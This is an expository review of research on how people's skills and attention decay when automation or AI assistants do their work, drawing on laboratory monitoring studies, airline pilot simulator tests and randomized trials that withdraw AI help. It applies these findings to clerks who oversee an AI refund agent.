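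In 2021, Avril, Cegarra and colleagues measured where people looked while doing three tasks for 90 minutes. One task was automated, at one of four levels of reliability. Some participants had planned takeovers and others had none. Without takeovers, people looked at a perfectly reliable automated task less and less, and at a totally unreliable one more and more. With takeovers, both trends were much weaker. In the groups without takeovers, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less.

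With planned takeovers, people kept watching a machine they might otherwise have ignored, but that isn't necessarily an improvement. Looking away from a machine that never fails is not complacency, and people who watch a broken machine more closely over time are learning something useful. If takeovers weaken both trends, they may partly prevent people from adjusting their attention to how the machine performs. Looking time also doesn't measure whether someone would have caught a failure, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the detection results from the 1990s.

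### From engine gauges to refund decisions

Like the clerks, people in the laboratory task monitored the software while busy with other work, which is when their monitoring was worst. Overseers of AI agents often have other work too, so this part of the finding probably applies to them.

An engine malfunction in the simulator has a fixed definition, and anyone who looks at the display at the right moment can recognize it, whereas an agent's decision to refund a missing parcel can look reasonable and still be wrong. A clerk whose attention has recovered would open more of those cases but might misjudge them. Failures were also far more common in the laboratory, because the researchers needed some in every ten-minute block to calculate its detection rate. The refund agent gets five decisions in a thousand wrong. Attention that lasts ten minutes when there is regularly something to find could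 fade faster when there is almost nothing.

Participants who noticed a failure only had to respond to it. They did not have to contradict a manager or delay a customer's money, so the results provide little evidence about willingness to overrule. They provide even less about what happens when one person returns control to another. A participant who took over the engine task for ten minutes received no new title and then handed control back to software. A deputy who has run a firm for six months and then goes back to reporting to the chief executive may become more assertive or more deferential for reasons that do not arise in a flight simulator.

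The longest follow-up after a period of manual control was little more than an hour, so the fading observed is not a reliable guide to how long the benefit lasts. It might be gone by the next morning, or regular takeovers might build a habit of checking that a single afternoon could not.

### Leaving people part of the task

A designer can have people do part of a task continuously rather than all of it occasionally. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, tested this on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions using stored rules. When the system failed after full automation, people took longer to make decisions, and the delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. People who had kept some control over the decisions retained more of that understanding, so they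 had better current knowledge, in the terms used for the refund desk, when they took over.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* separates four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out. In the experiment, the person, the computer or both performed these functions in various combinations, and 30 people experienced several automation failures. At the refund desk, partial automation could mean that the agent drafts a decision for the clerk to approve, or that the clerk decides and the agent makes the payment. Only the second requires the clerk to practice the judgment needed during an outage.

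Later evidence mostly favors keeping people involved, with exceptions. Slides from the National Academies summarize a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, which found that with a higher degree of automation, people look less at the process the machine is running and fail to notice when it goes wrong. However, results from Lorenz and colleagues (2002) suggest that a higher degree of automation can sometimes preserve awareness and skill better, possibly because a machine that takes over more of the routine work leaves people more time to look around, as Bainbridge's cockpit examples also suggested.

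Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested 12 pilots under full and partial automation of a targeting task. Under full automation, the computer found a target, identified it and fired. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot fired. The pilots always steered and monitored a set of lights and gauges. Hancock expected full automation to help most with steering and monitoring because it left the pilots less to do, but they responded faster to the lights and gauges when they still had to fire the weapon themselves.

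This fits Young and Stanton's suggestion that attention shrinks to match a lighter workload, but an extra task could also explain it. Hancock had told the pilots that after the fully automated trial they would have to report how many targets the system had correctly destroyed, so they had to keep count while watching everything else. The automated trials also lasted only six minutes, with about one target a minute, whereas a clerk who approves the agent's refunds all day could easily start approving them without reading. The experiment supports leaving people a real action to perform, at least for short periods, but it did not test how well the pilots would cope if the targeting system stopped altogether.

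### How often to switch, and who decides

Very short spells of automation don't seem to do much harm to later manual performance. In the first experiment of the series in Morrison, 24 non-pilots did three tasks by hand for ten minutes, had one of them automated for ten minutes, and then did all three by hand again. They performed about 4% better on average than before the automation, but the difference was not significant. Practice on the tasks may have hidden a small loss.

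In another experiment, software could take over the steering task for two minutes at a time, and control changed between three and ten times in a 20-minute session. Performance seemed to be worse with more switches, according to a preliminary analysis. Participants chose when to switch in some sessions, and the computer set the timing in others. To make the comparison fair, the researchers recorded when one participant chose to switch and imposed the same timing on another. The drop in performance was smaller when participants chose for themselves.

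This supports letting clerks decide when to take work back from the agent, but people may not choose well when it matters most. In another experiment in the same volume, Harris, Hancock and Arthur let participants decide when to use automation. Tired participants who were managing their fuel badly rarely turned it on. Clerks would face the opposite decision, when to take work back rather than hand it over, but in both cases people have to notice that their own performance is slipping. A sensible compromise would be to require a minimum amount of manual work from everyone and let each clerk choose when to do it.

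Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 experiments on adaptive automation published since 2000, so it leaves out the 1996 experiment. Compared with fixed automation or manual work, adaptive automation produced modest gains of about 0.35 standard deviations in task performance and about 0.30 in safety-related measures, such as detecting critical events. These numbers are best treated as rough, because the confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 on either side, which would be a strange coincidence in three separate calculations.

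In the review, systems that switched according to the person's state, such as a high workload, had the largest benefits, and systems that switched according to performance had the smallest and least consistent ones. This does not settle whether the 57% rule works, because in the performance-triggered systems Johnson describes, the machine steps in when the person makes a mistake, which can annoy people who felt able to recover by themselves. In the experiments from the 1990s, poor performance gave the person more to do. Clerks might resent that too, particularly if everyone knows that only the careless ones get manual work, which would be a reason to prefer a schedule.

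The experiments in the review also provide little evidence about lasting skill. None of the 35 measured long-term retention, and only two had people do the task manually afterward. One found no difference between people who had used adaptive automation and those who had used fixed automation. The other found a slight decline after adaptive automation, because the machine had handled the critical parts and people had less practice at them. A shop would have the same problem if it gave clerks a regular share of easy refunds to decide by hand but left every disputed parcel to the AI agent.

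## Tests of what pilots and other trained operators retain

Skill decay is easier to study in airline pilots than in people who spend an hour in a laboratory, because pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend years supervising an autopilot. Researchers can put them in a simulator, switch off the automation and test which skills they have kept.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots who had flown an average of 17,844 hours. They had spent 73% of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which holds the whole route and guides the aircraft along it. All 16 had learned to fly on basic instruments and to navigate by radio beacons. Only two still practiced flying without any automated guidance, and none practiced beacon navigation.

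To test hand-flying, the researchers left the route in the computer and varied how much help the pilots had in following it. In one condition, the autopilot flew. In another, pilots flew by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. In the hardest, they flew by hand using only the basic instruments. An error meant straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or going far enough off course to push the course indicator to the end of its scale.

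The table gives the percentage of assignments that pilots missed. In a missed approach, the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. The localizer and glide slope are radio beams that keep the aircraft lined up with the runway and on the correct descent path. The researchers tested the autopilot only during arrival.

| Phase and assignment | Autopilot | By hand with flight director | By hand on basic instruments |
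|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: localizer | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: glide slope | – | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | – | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | – | 0% | 0% |
| Missed approach: course | – | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | – | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | – | 0% | 6% |

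Pilots rarely went off course, and the differences between conditions during arrival and approach were not statistically significant. Speed during the missed approach was the exception. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it. (The article's discussion has the two conditions the other way round, but the counts in its table are clear.)

The pilots had more serious trouble when they had to navigate by beacon, without the computer and its map. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error. Nearly all of them could still work the old equipment, though one failed to tune a beacon and one had difficulty flying to it. They made errors when they had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged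 where to break off the landing, most of them by miles. Three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterward.

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have announced instrument faults, then introduced three. The pilot's altimeter lagged, then the heading indicator gave a skewed reading, and finally a blockage made every airspeed indicator in the cockpit wrong. The same kind of failure preceded the loss of Air France 447.

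| Share of pilots who… | Altimeter | Heading | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| cross-checked other instruments | 69% | 63% | 94% |
| diagnosed the fault | 81% | 56% | 94% |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 75% | 38% | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not look at the working altimeter or heading indicator elsewhere in the cockpit. All five pilots who failed to cross-check the altimeter left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who had practiced with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

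Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact but their cognitive skills were not. The error counts alone show a less clear difference. In the table's totals, pilots missed 34 of 336 assignments (10%) when flying by hand on basic instruments and made errors on 27 of 160 navigation tasks (17%). The size of the errors differed more. When pilots missed an altitude during the arrival on basic instruments, they were off by 732 feet on average. When they missed one while navigating by beacon, they were off by 4,686 feet, because they had not started the descent.

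### What the pilots were thinking about

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the current task, the flight in general, or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when flying by hand with the flight director, and 7% on basic instruments. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) describes a companion study from the same simulator sessions, which found that pilots' minds sometimes wandered during uneventful periods that the automation was supposed to free for planning.

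Mind-wandering was not significantly related to errors in hand-flying, but it correlated with navigation errors (0.56, 95% confidence interval about 0.09 to 0.83) and with the number of stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76, 95% confidence interval about 0.42 to 0.91). These estimates are imprecise because there were only sixteen pilots.

The researchers' explanation is that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow along while the computer works, and lose them if they don't. If so, refund clerks could stay in practice by reading the agent's cases carefully. But a correlation can't establish this. Less conscientious pilots might both daydream more and navigate worse, without either causing the other, or some pilots might have been tired that day. To find out, researchers would have to get pilots to monitor more actively for several months and then retest them. Casner and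 colleagues call for such a study, but doubt that people can be made much better at watching a system that seldom fails.

### What one test of 16 people can establish

In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014), John Hansman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calls 16 pilots a reasonable number, given how expensive realistic simulator studies are. Seven of the 16 misjudged where to break off the landing, but with so small a sample, the true rate among similar pilots could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 67%. It is safer to conclude that most similar pilots would make at least one navigation error, since 15 of the 16 did.

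A bigger problem is that the researchers had no earlier test to compare against, so in the notation of the refund test, they measured A₁ without A₀. They know that the pilots once trained in beacon navigation and no longer practiced it, but not how well the pilots used to do it. Some of the errors may also have had other causes. Most of the pilots had never flown to the airport in the scenario, and the copilot had instructions not to point out mistakes, which a real copilot would do.

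An older experiment, published in 1971, partly fills this gap. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. These pilots had stopped flying altogether, whereas the 747 pilots flew about 620 hours a year with automation. The same pattern appears in both studies, which is reassuring, but neither shows how quickly skills decay in people who supervise a machine every day.

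Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, wrongly credits Casner and colleagues with measuring a 30% decline in cognitive skills over four months without practice, and uses the figure in a model of how often pilots should train. With that figure and Leonidov's threshold of 80% of original skill, pilots would need practice every two and a half months, but no measurement supports that interval.

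### Studies that found worse hand-flying

Other research is less reassuring about manual control. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days and the first officers 16.6. The airline picked the pilots at random and put the session on their work schedule. This avoids a weakness of volunteer studies, which confident pilots may be more likely to join.

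At the end of a night shift, 27 captains and 30 first officers each had to break off a landing. The autopilot then failed, and they flew the second approach by hand on basic instruments. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed beyond the limits for a pilot's license test. With numbers this small, this difference could be chance (an exact test gives p = 0.07). The difference in accuracy is much harder to attribute to chance, because the captains' typical error was more than twice as large as the first officers' in both directions.

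The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) improves on that comparison with 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the best predictor of performance, with long-haul pilots doing worse, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot*, which analyzes how pilots moved the sidestick, also links fine control to recent practice, especially in long-haul fleets. The long-haul and short-haul pilots still flew different aircraft, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain, but rank alone can't explain it.

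Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline who had just passed their annual proficiency check. They flew an approach and a missed approach in a crosswind, with one engine out and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. An examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable, meaning safe but not a model for other pilots. Pilots could apparently pass the annual check even if their hand-flying was quite weak.

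In Ebbatson's study, pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their speed more steadily (a correlation of 0.44). Total flying hours made no difference. Ebbatson tested dozens of measures, so some of the weaker correlations are probably chance, but this was one of the strongest. The cause is harder to establish, because pilots can often choose whether to fly an approach by hand, and those who do it well may choose to do it more. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid hand-flying because they don't want to trigger alerts in airline flight-data monitoring. If unsure pilots worry most about these alerts, weak skill leads to less practice, as well as less practice leading to weak skill.

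Pilots' opinions of their own skill are an unreliable substitute for testing. In a study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 airline pilots flew five basic maneuvers without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every maneuver was below the standard for an American airline pilot's certificate. Ebbatson's pilots were more pessimistic, and 77% said automation had made their hand-flying worse.

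### Whether the studies conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the researchers measured errors. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off course only when the indicator reached the end of its scale, normally two dots from the center. Haslbeck and colleagues set the limit at one dot, so a drift of a dot and a half would count as an error in their study but not in Casner's. They also measured accuracy throughout the approach.

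Casner and colleagues compared one group of pilots' performance on different kinds of task, while Haslbeck and Ebbatson compared different pilots on hand-flying alone. Long-haul captains may well be worse at hand-flying than short-haul first officers, but still much better at hand-flying than at navigating without a computer.

Speed control was the weakest part of hand-flying in the 747 simulator and the part most closely tied to recent practice among Ebbatson's pilots. Managing speed takes some thinking ahead, because a large aircraft responds slowly. Expert pilots told Ebbatson that they rely on a mental model of how the aircraft will behave, so hand-flying is partly a cognitive skill.

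The studies disagree about whether practice protects hand-flying skills. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and errors, while the other researchers found that practice mattered more than experience. I would trust the larger studies, because only two of Casner's pilots ever practiced on basic instruments, so there was almost nobody to compare the rest with.

### How fast a skill fades and comes back

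None of these airline studies shows how fast skills decay, because each tested its pilots only once. Working pilots can't stop flying for months for an experiment, so Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, trained 38 novices at Delft University of Technology. Participants used a sidestick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving horizon. They practiced 100 runs of 90 seconds each over four days. One group came back after six months, another after three and six months, and a third after two, four and six months.

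During training, the average error fell from about 4.9 to 1.3 degrees in pitch (nose up or down) and from about 6.4 to 1.8 degrees in roll (tilting sideways). When participants first came back, the average error had risen by 0.19 degrees in pitch and 0.58 in roll, so they had lost roughly 5% and 13% of their improvement. The loss was about the same whether they had been away for two, three or six months, which suggests that skill drops early and then levels off. The researchers had expected it to decline slowly at first and then faster. With only 12 or 13 people in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

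Participants relearned the task faster than they had first learned it. Those who took a six-month break had originally needed about 10 runs to halve the gap between their current pitch error and their best level, but needed fewer than three after the break. The improvement in roll was smaller, from about 15 runs to 10. Wijlens and colleagues cite earlier studies in which retraining hardly ever took more than half the original training time.

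The experiment also comes close to measuring carry-over for a skill. Each test at two, three and four months consisted of five runs, which gave participants seven and a half minutes of practice. After two months away, this practice returned them to their level at the end of training, but after three months it did not quite do so. At six months, the groups that had practiced in between were not significantly better than the group that hadn't, and the group with one practice session had the worst average. Wijlens and colleagues still suggest that short, frequent refreshers can limit decay, and the group with two sessions was the only one that showed no significant loss at six months. But the direct comparison between the groups doesn't confirm a benefit, so the evidence is much stronger for fast relearning than for lasting carry-over.

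In a thesis on the same experiment, *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills*, Wijlens (2019) concludes that an accurate decay curve would require more participants and gaps ranging from hours to several years. Wijlens and colleagues note that many researchers who have looked for a universal curve doubt that one exists, and that past studies are hard to compare fairly because their measures differed so much.

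### Using an aid, and staying away altogether

Keeping a symbol on a horizon takes motor control and little deliberation, so it is not very similar to deciding refunds. Flight planning is closer because it requires calculating times, distances and fuel from several pieces of information. *An Evaluation of Cognitive Skill Degradation in Information Automation* describes an experiment in which participants made such calculations five times, once every two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to work manually, use automation, or alternate between the two.

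Volz (2018) reports in *Cognitive skill degradation* that calculation and estimation skills had degraded after nine weeks, and that using the automated aid was not enough to maintain them. People who had gone a period without the manual method took longer to use it and found it more work. The study randomly assigned participants, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons between airline pilots, whose fleets were not randomly assigned.

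The result also suggests that refund clerks may not stay in practice just because they still see the same kinds of cases. Someone who enters numbers into an aid sees the problem and the answer but skips the steps between them, and a clerk who approves the agent's decisions may be doing much the same. A clerk who works out a decision before looking at the agent's would get real practice, though Volz did not test that arrangement.

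The COVID-19 pandemic kept many pilots on the ground for months, and their return was a good opportunity to measure what skills they had lost, but published skill tests of those pilots are hard to find. The nearest substitute is *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It compared eight pilots who were current with eight who had been away from flying for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. Each pilot flew seven scenarios in an Airbus A320 or Boeing 737 simulator.

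Collecting information, integrating it and estimating appeared more vulnerable than predicting, planning and communicating, and pilots who had been away longest seemed to do the first three slightly less often. Estimation was also a weak point in Volz's work. The evidence on planning ahead is less clear. The 747 pilots often failed to work out what came next, but they were navigating without their usual computer. Lubold and colleagues caution that time away did not explain all the differences, and groups of eight are too small to separate its effect confidently from those of age, experience or aircraft type.

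Pilots' knowledge of what the flight management computer, autopilot and related systems do, and how they interact, seemed to fade most. Pilots need this knowledge to supervise the automation, and they had stopped using it when they stopped flying.

### From the cockpit to the refund desk

A refund clerk's closest equivalent to hand-flying is finding the right screen and entering a decision, which should come back quickly after a long break. Handling a disputed claim is more like dealing with the faulty altimeter. The clerk has to realize that the agent's account of a missing parcel doesn't fit, look for independent evidence and decide what to believe. If the pilot findings also apply to clerks, this part of the job is more likely to suffer.

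The pilot results also suggest that the shop should change how it tests its clerks. Nearly all the Boeing 747 pilots said that something was wrong, so they would have done very well on a test of noticing alone. The shop should also record whether a clerk who suspects an error opens the courier's record and the customer's past claims, and whether the clerk then makes the right decision. It should use both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of fraud in the tests, because practice with familiar instrument failures didn't seem to help pilots with new ones.

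Clerks may still do better than pilots, because refunds can usually wait, while many of the pilots' worst results came during busy moments such as the missed approach.

Other differences are less favorable. Airline pilots learn their skills thoroughly, and regulators and airlines keep testing them. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings might not hold if initial training weakened, which is a concern for clerks hired after the agent arrived. A pilot who doubts an altimeter can also check it against another and get a definite answer, but the courier's record may also be wrong.

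An autopilot also behaves much the same from one year to the next, while a supplier can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight. A clerk's knowledge of how the agent tends to fail can then go out of date even if the clerk has forgotten nothing. If the agent resumes control after a ten-day outage, clerks probably remember it well enough to supervise it, but they may not after six months of running refunds themselves, especially if the supplier has changed it in the meantime.

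## Randomized trials that take AI assistance away

Comparisons between airline pilots can't isolate the effect of practice, because the pilots weren't randomly assigned to fly by hand. Researchers who study AI assistants can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets the assistant, taking it away after a while and testing everyone without it. Such a trial compares the readiness at takeover of people who had the AI with that of people who never did. The participants usually did their own work with the AI's help rather than supervising it, so they are more like a refund clerk who asks a chatbot for advice than one who watches an agent.

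### An assistant that disappears after ten minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three online experiments with 1,222 participants. The first gave 354 people 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half, chosen at random, had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems but not for the last three. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so participants only had to type "answer?" to get the solution. Everyone could skip problems, and their pay did not depend on getting them right.

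People who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% for controls. They also skipped more of these problems, 20% compared with 11%.

Much of this gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They wanted to leave out people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But a weak participant with the assistant could pass this test by copying answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 controls (26%) and only 6 of 191 people in the AI group (3%), so the control group lost far more of its weakest members. If the excluded people had solved between 10% and 25% of the last three problems, counting them would shrink the gap from 17 points to between 2 and 5.

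Liu and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and their second experiment fixed it. All 667 participants first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers dropped only those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. This time the AI group scored 71% and the controls 77%. The difference was statistically significant but imprecise, plausibly anywhere from 1 to 12 points. The rise in skipped problems was not significant. On the refund shop's test with 20 bad requests, a six-point gap would mean a clerk misses about one more.

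The third experiment used reading problems. Each had two short texts that disagreed, and participants chose how one text's author would respond to the other. After five problems with the assistant and three without, the gap was larger again.

| Experiment | People counted | Solved after losing the AI | Solved by controls | Skipped after losing the AI | Skipped by controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
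| Fractions, flawed selection | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, corrected | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, and skipping accounts for about half of the gap in each experiment (9 of 17 points in the first, 3 of 6 in the second and 7 of 13 in the third). Wrong answers account for the rest. This split does not cleanly separate effort from ability, because some people skip problems they could never have solved and others give wrong answers because they are in a hurry.

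Lower effort is a more likely explanation for the reading result than lost skill, since people don't forget how to read in ten minutes. For the fractions result, missed practice is another plausible explanation, because the controls had just worked through similar problems by hand, and one of the three test problems was identical to one they had already done.

### People who were still learning

Missed practice matters more when someone is learning a subject for the first time. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a plain chat version of GPT-4, and others had a tutoring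 version that had the teachers' solutions and gave hints instead of answers.

The plain version raised practice grades by 48% but lowered exam grades by 17%. The tutoring version raised practice grades by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam grades. These percentages are relative to low control scores. The control classes averaged 32 out of 100 on the exam, and classes with the plain version scored about five points lower. Students who had used the plain version did not think they had learned less.

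In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them did two tasks with Trio, half with access to an assistant based on GPT-4o, and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 7 points, and was not significantly faster at the tasks.

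The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested the ability to find and diagnose errors, the skill an overseer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the control group did better because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them without help. They expect coding agents to damage skills more than their chat assistant did, because people using agents don't have to work out what to ask. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gives this prediction some support. People who used coding agents were quicker and more accurate at first, but they lost this advantage when they had to extend the code without the agents, and they understood their own code less well.

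These trials tested people within an hour or two, but Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, waited 45 days before giving a surprise test. He gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a presentation on a topic in AI, and randomly assigned half of them to use ChatGPT. On the test, the ChatGPT group answered 57.5% of the questions correctly, and the other group answered 68.5% correctly.

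Part of the reason is that the ChatGPT group studied for 3.2 hours on average, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. Adjusting for study time reduces the gap from 11 points to 6.5. Barcaui reports that this smaller gap is still significant, but the standard errors printed for the two adjusted averages imply a confidence interval that includes zero. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group really avoided AI. There was no test right after the presentations, so the ChatGPT group may have forgotten more or learned less in the first place. The article's forgetting curves can't distinguish between these explanations because they assume that both groups started at 100%.

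#### Lost skill and skill never acquired

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) formally defines people as deskilled if they make worse decisions without the algorithm than they would have made had they never used it. A randomized trial estimates this difference, but the difference doesn't show whether anyone forgot anything.

Suppose a veteran clerk's score falls from 18 out of 20 to 15 while the agent does the work, and a similar clerk without an agent stays at 18. Now suppose a new clerk improves from 8 to 11 with the agent, while another new clerk improves from 8 to 14 without it. Both clerks who had the agent end up three points behind, but only the veteran lost skill. The students in Turkey and the programmers learning Trio were in the new clerk's position, so their results are good evidence about staff hired after the agent arrives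 but very little evidence about how fast veterans decline.

The shop may also find the new clerk's problem harder to notice. *AI as Teammate* points out that lost skill shows up when people do worse on assessments they used to pass. A new clerk has no earlier score to fall from, and steady improvement from 8 to 11 could look like successful training.

### Answers or explanations

At the end of the corrected fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had used the assistant. Nearly all of the loss was among those who said they had mainly asked it for answers.

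| Use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved after the AI was gone | Change from own pretest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 points |
| Controls, who had no assistant | – | 77% | +1 point |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so we can't conclude from the table that asking for answers lowered people's solve rate by 12 points or that asking for hints did no harm. People who ignored the assistant got no more help from it than the controls, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher, probably because they were more able or more determined to begin with. All the groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was only three easy problems, so it was a weak measure of either quality. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been less interested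 in fractions from the start.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern when they watched recordings of how the programmers worked.

| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
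| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The control group scored roughly 66%, judging from the averages in this table and the overall difference between the groups. Programmers who asked conceptual questions therefore did about as well as people without AI. The two who scored 86% copied the AI's code, as the fastest group did, but then asked the AI questions about it. Groups of two to seven people are far too small to rank the methods, and the programmers also chose their own methods. The low score of those who had the AI fix errors is still relevant to a refund manager. They sent the most queries and took the longest, so a manager watching them might have thought they were learning a lot.

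Stronger evidence comes from experiments that changed how people used the AI. In Turkey, researchers randomly chose which classes got a tutoring version of GPT-4. This version withheld answers, but it also had the correct solutions, whereas the plain version gave a correct answer only 51% of the time. Students who used the plain version may have done badly on the exam because it had taught them wrong methods.

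An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, checks whether bad answers in practice hurt students on the exam. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem, so any such harm should have been greatest on the matching problems. There was no significant sign of this for errors of logic, by far the most common kind, though arithmetic errors may have done a little harm. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse mainly because they used the AI as a "crutch".

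*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested the mechanism more directly. Some participants received feedback that prompted them to think about how they were learning while they used an AI assistant. They handed fewer problems to the assistant than people who had only the assistant, and later did better without it. A reward for effort made no significant difference. The feedback may also have helped people think in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that requesting fewer answers caused the whole improvement. But the feedback was randomly assigned, which makes this better evidence than either table.

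### Surprise, frustration and effort

People who lose a helpful tool may be annoyed or need a minute to adjust, so a test that starts right away could measure that reaction rather than their ability.

As a precaution, Liu and colleagues told the AI group that ChatGPT would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. In the corrected fraction experiment and the reading experiment, the controls also had a sidebar, with worked examples or reading tips, which disappeared at the same point. This controls for the change on the screen, but less well for frustration, because losing a page of tips is not much like losing a tool that supplies every answer. Participants who had used the AI for hints also lost it and still matched the controls, which suggests that the removal alone didn't upset everyone, though these participants may have been unusually patient.

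Frustration at losing the tool is a much less plausible explanation for the school trial's results. The exam counted toward students' grades, so they had good reason to try, and it came at the end of every session, so they knew to expect it by the second session at the latest. Classes with the tutoring version also lost a tool that had helped them far more during practice than the other version helped its users. If frustration had lowered exam grades, those classes should have suffered most, but they did about as well as the controls. Frustration doesn't explain Barcaui's result well either, because it had 45 days to pass.

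So surprise can't explain the learning results, but it might explain part of what Liu and colleagues found. They suggest a similar explanation, that working alone feels slower and harder once people are used to an AI that finishes a task in seconds. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do by themselves. They tested neither idea, and they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

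*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarizes a study that tracked people's accuracy over several weeks. Their accuracy at the start of a session, before they used AI, did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items just after using AI got worse from week to week. This looks more like an after-effect that grows with use than a steady loss of skill, although the lack of detectable improvement does not rule out a small loss as well.

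If the refund shop's clerks put in less effort for an hour, the first morning of an outage will go badly, but they won't need retraining. They will need a slow start, or a supervisor who insists that they open the difficult cases. Effort may also be less of a problem at work than online. Liu's participants earned the same fee whether they solved a problem or skipped it, but if a clerk skips every disputed parcel, someone will soon complain.

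### Trials that found no harm

Several recent trials found little or no loss in performance after the AI was taken away. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, people who had learned with an ordinary AI assistant scored 62% on a test without AI, and those who had learned without AI scored 65%, not a significant difference. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that earlier AI use did no harm in a follow-up exercise without AI, and participants with less education did slightly better if they had used it. The paper describes this as short-run performance, not lasting skill.

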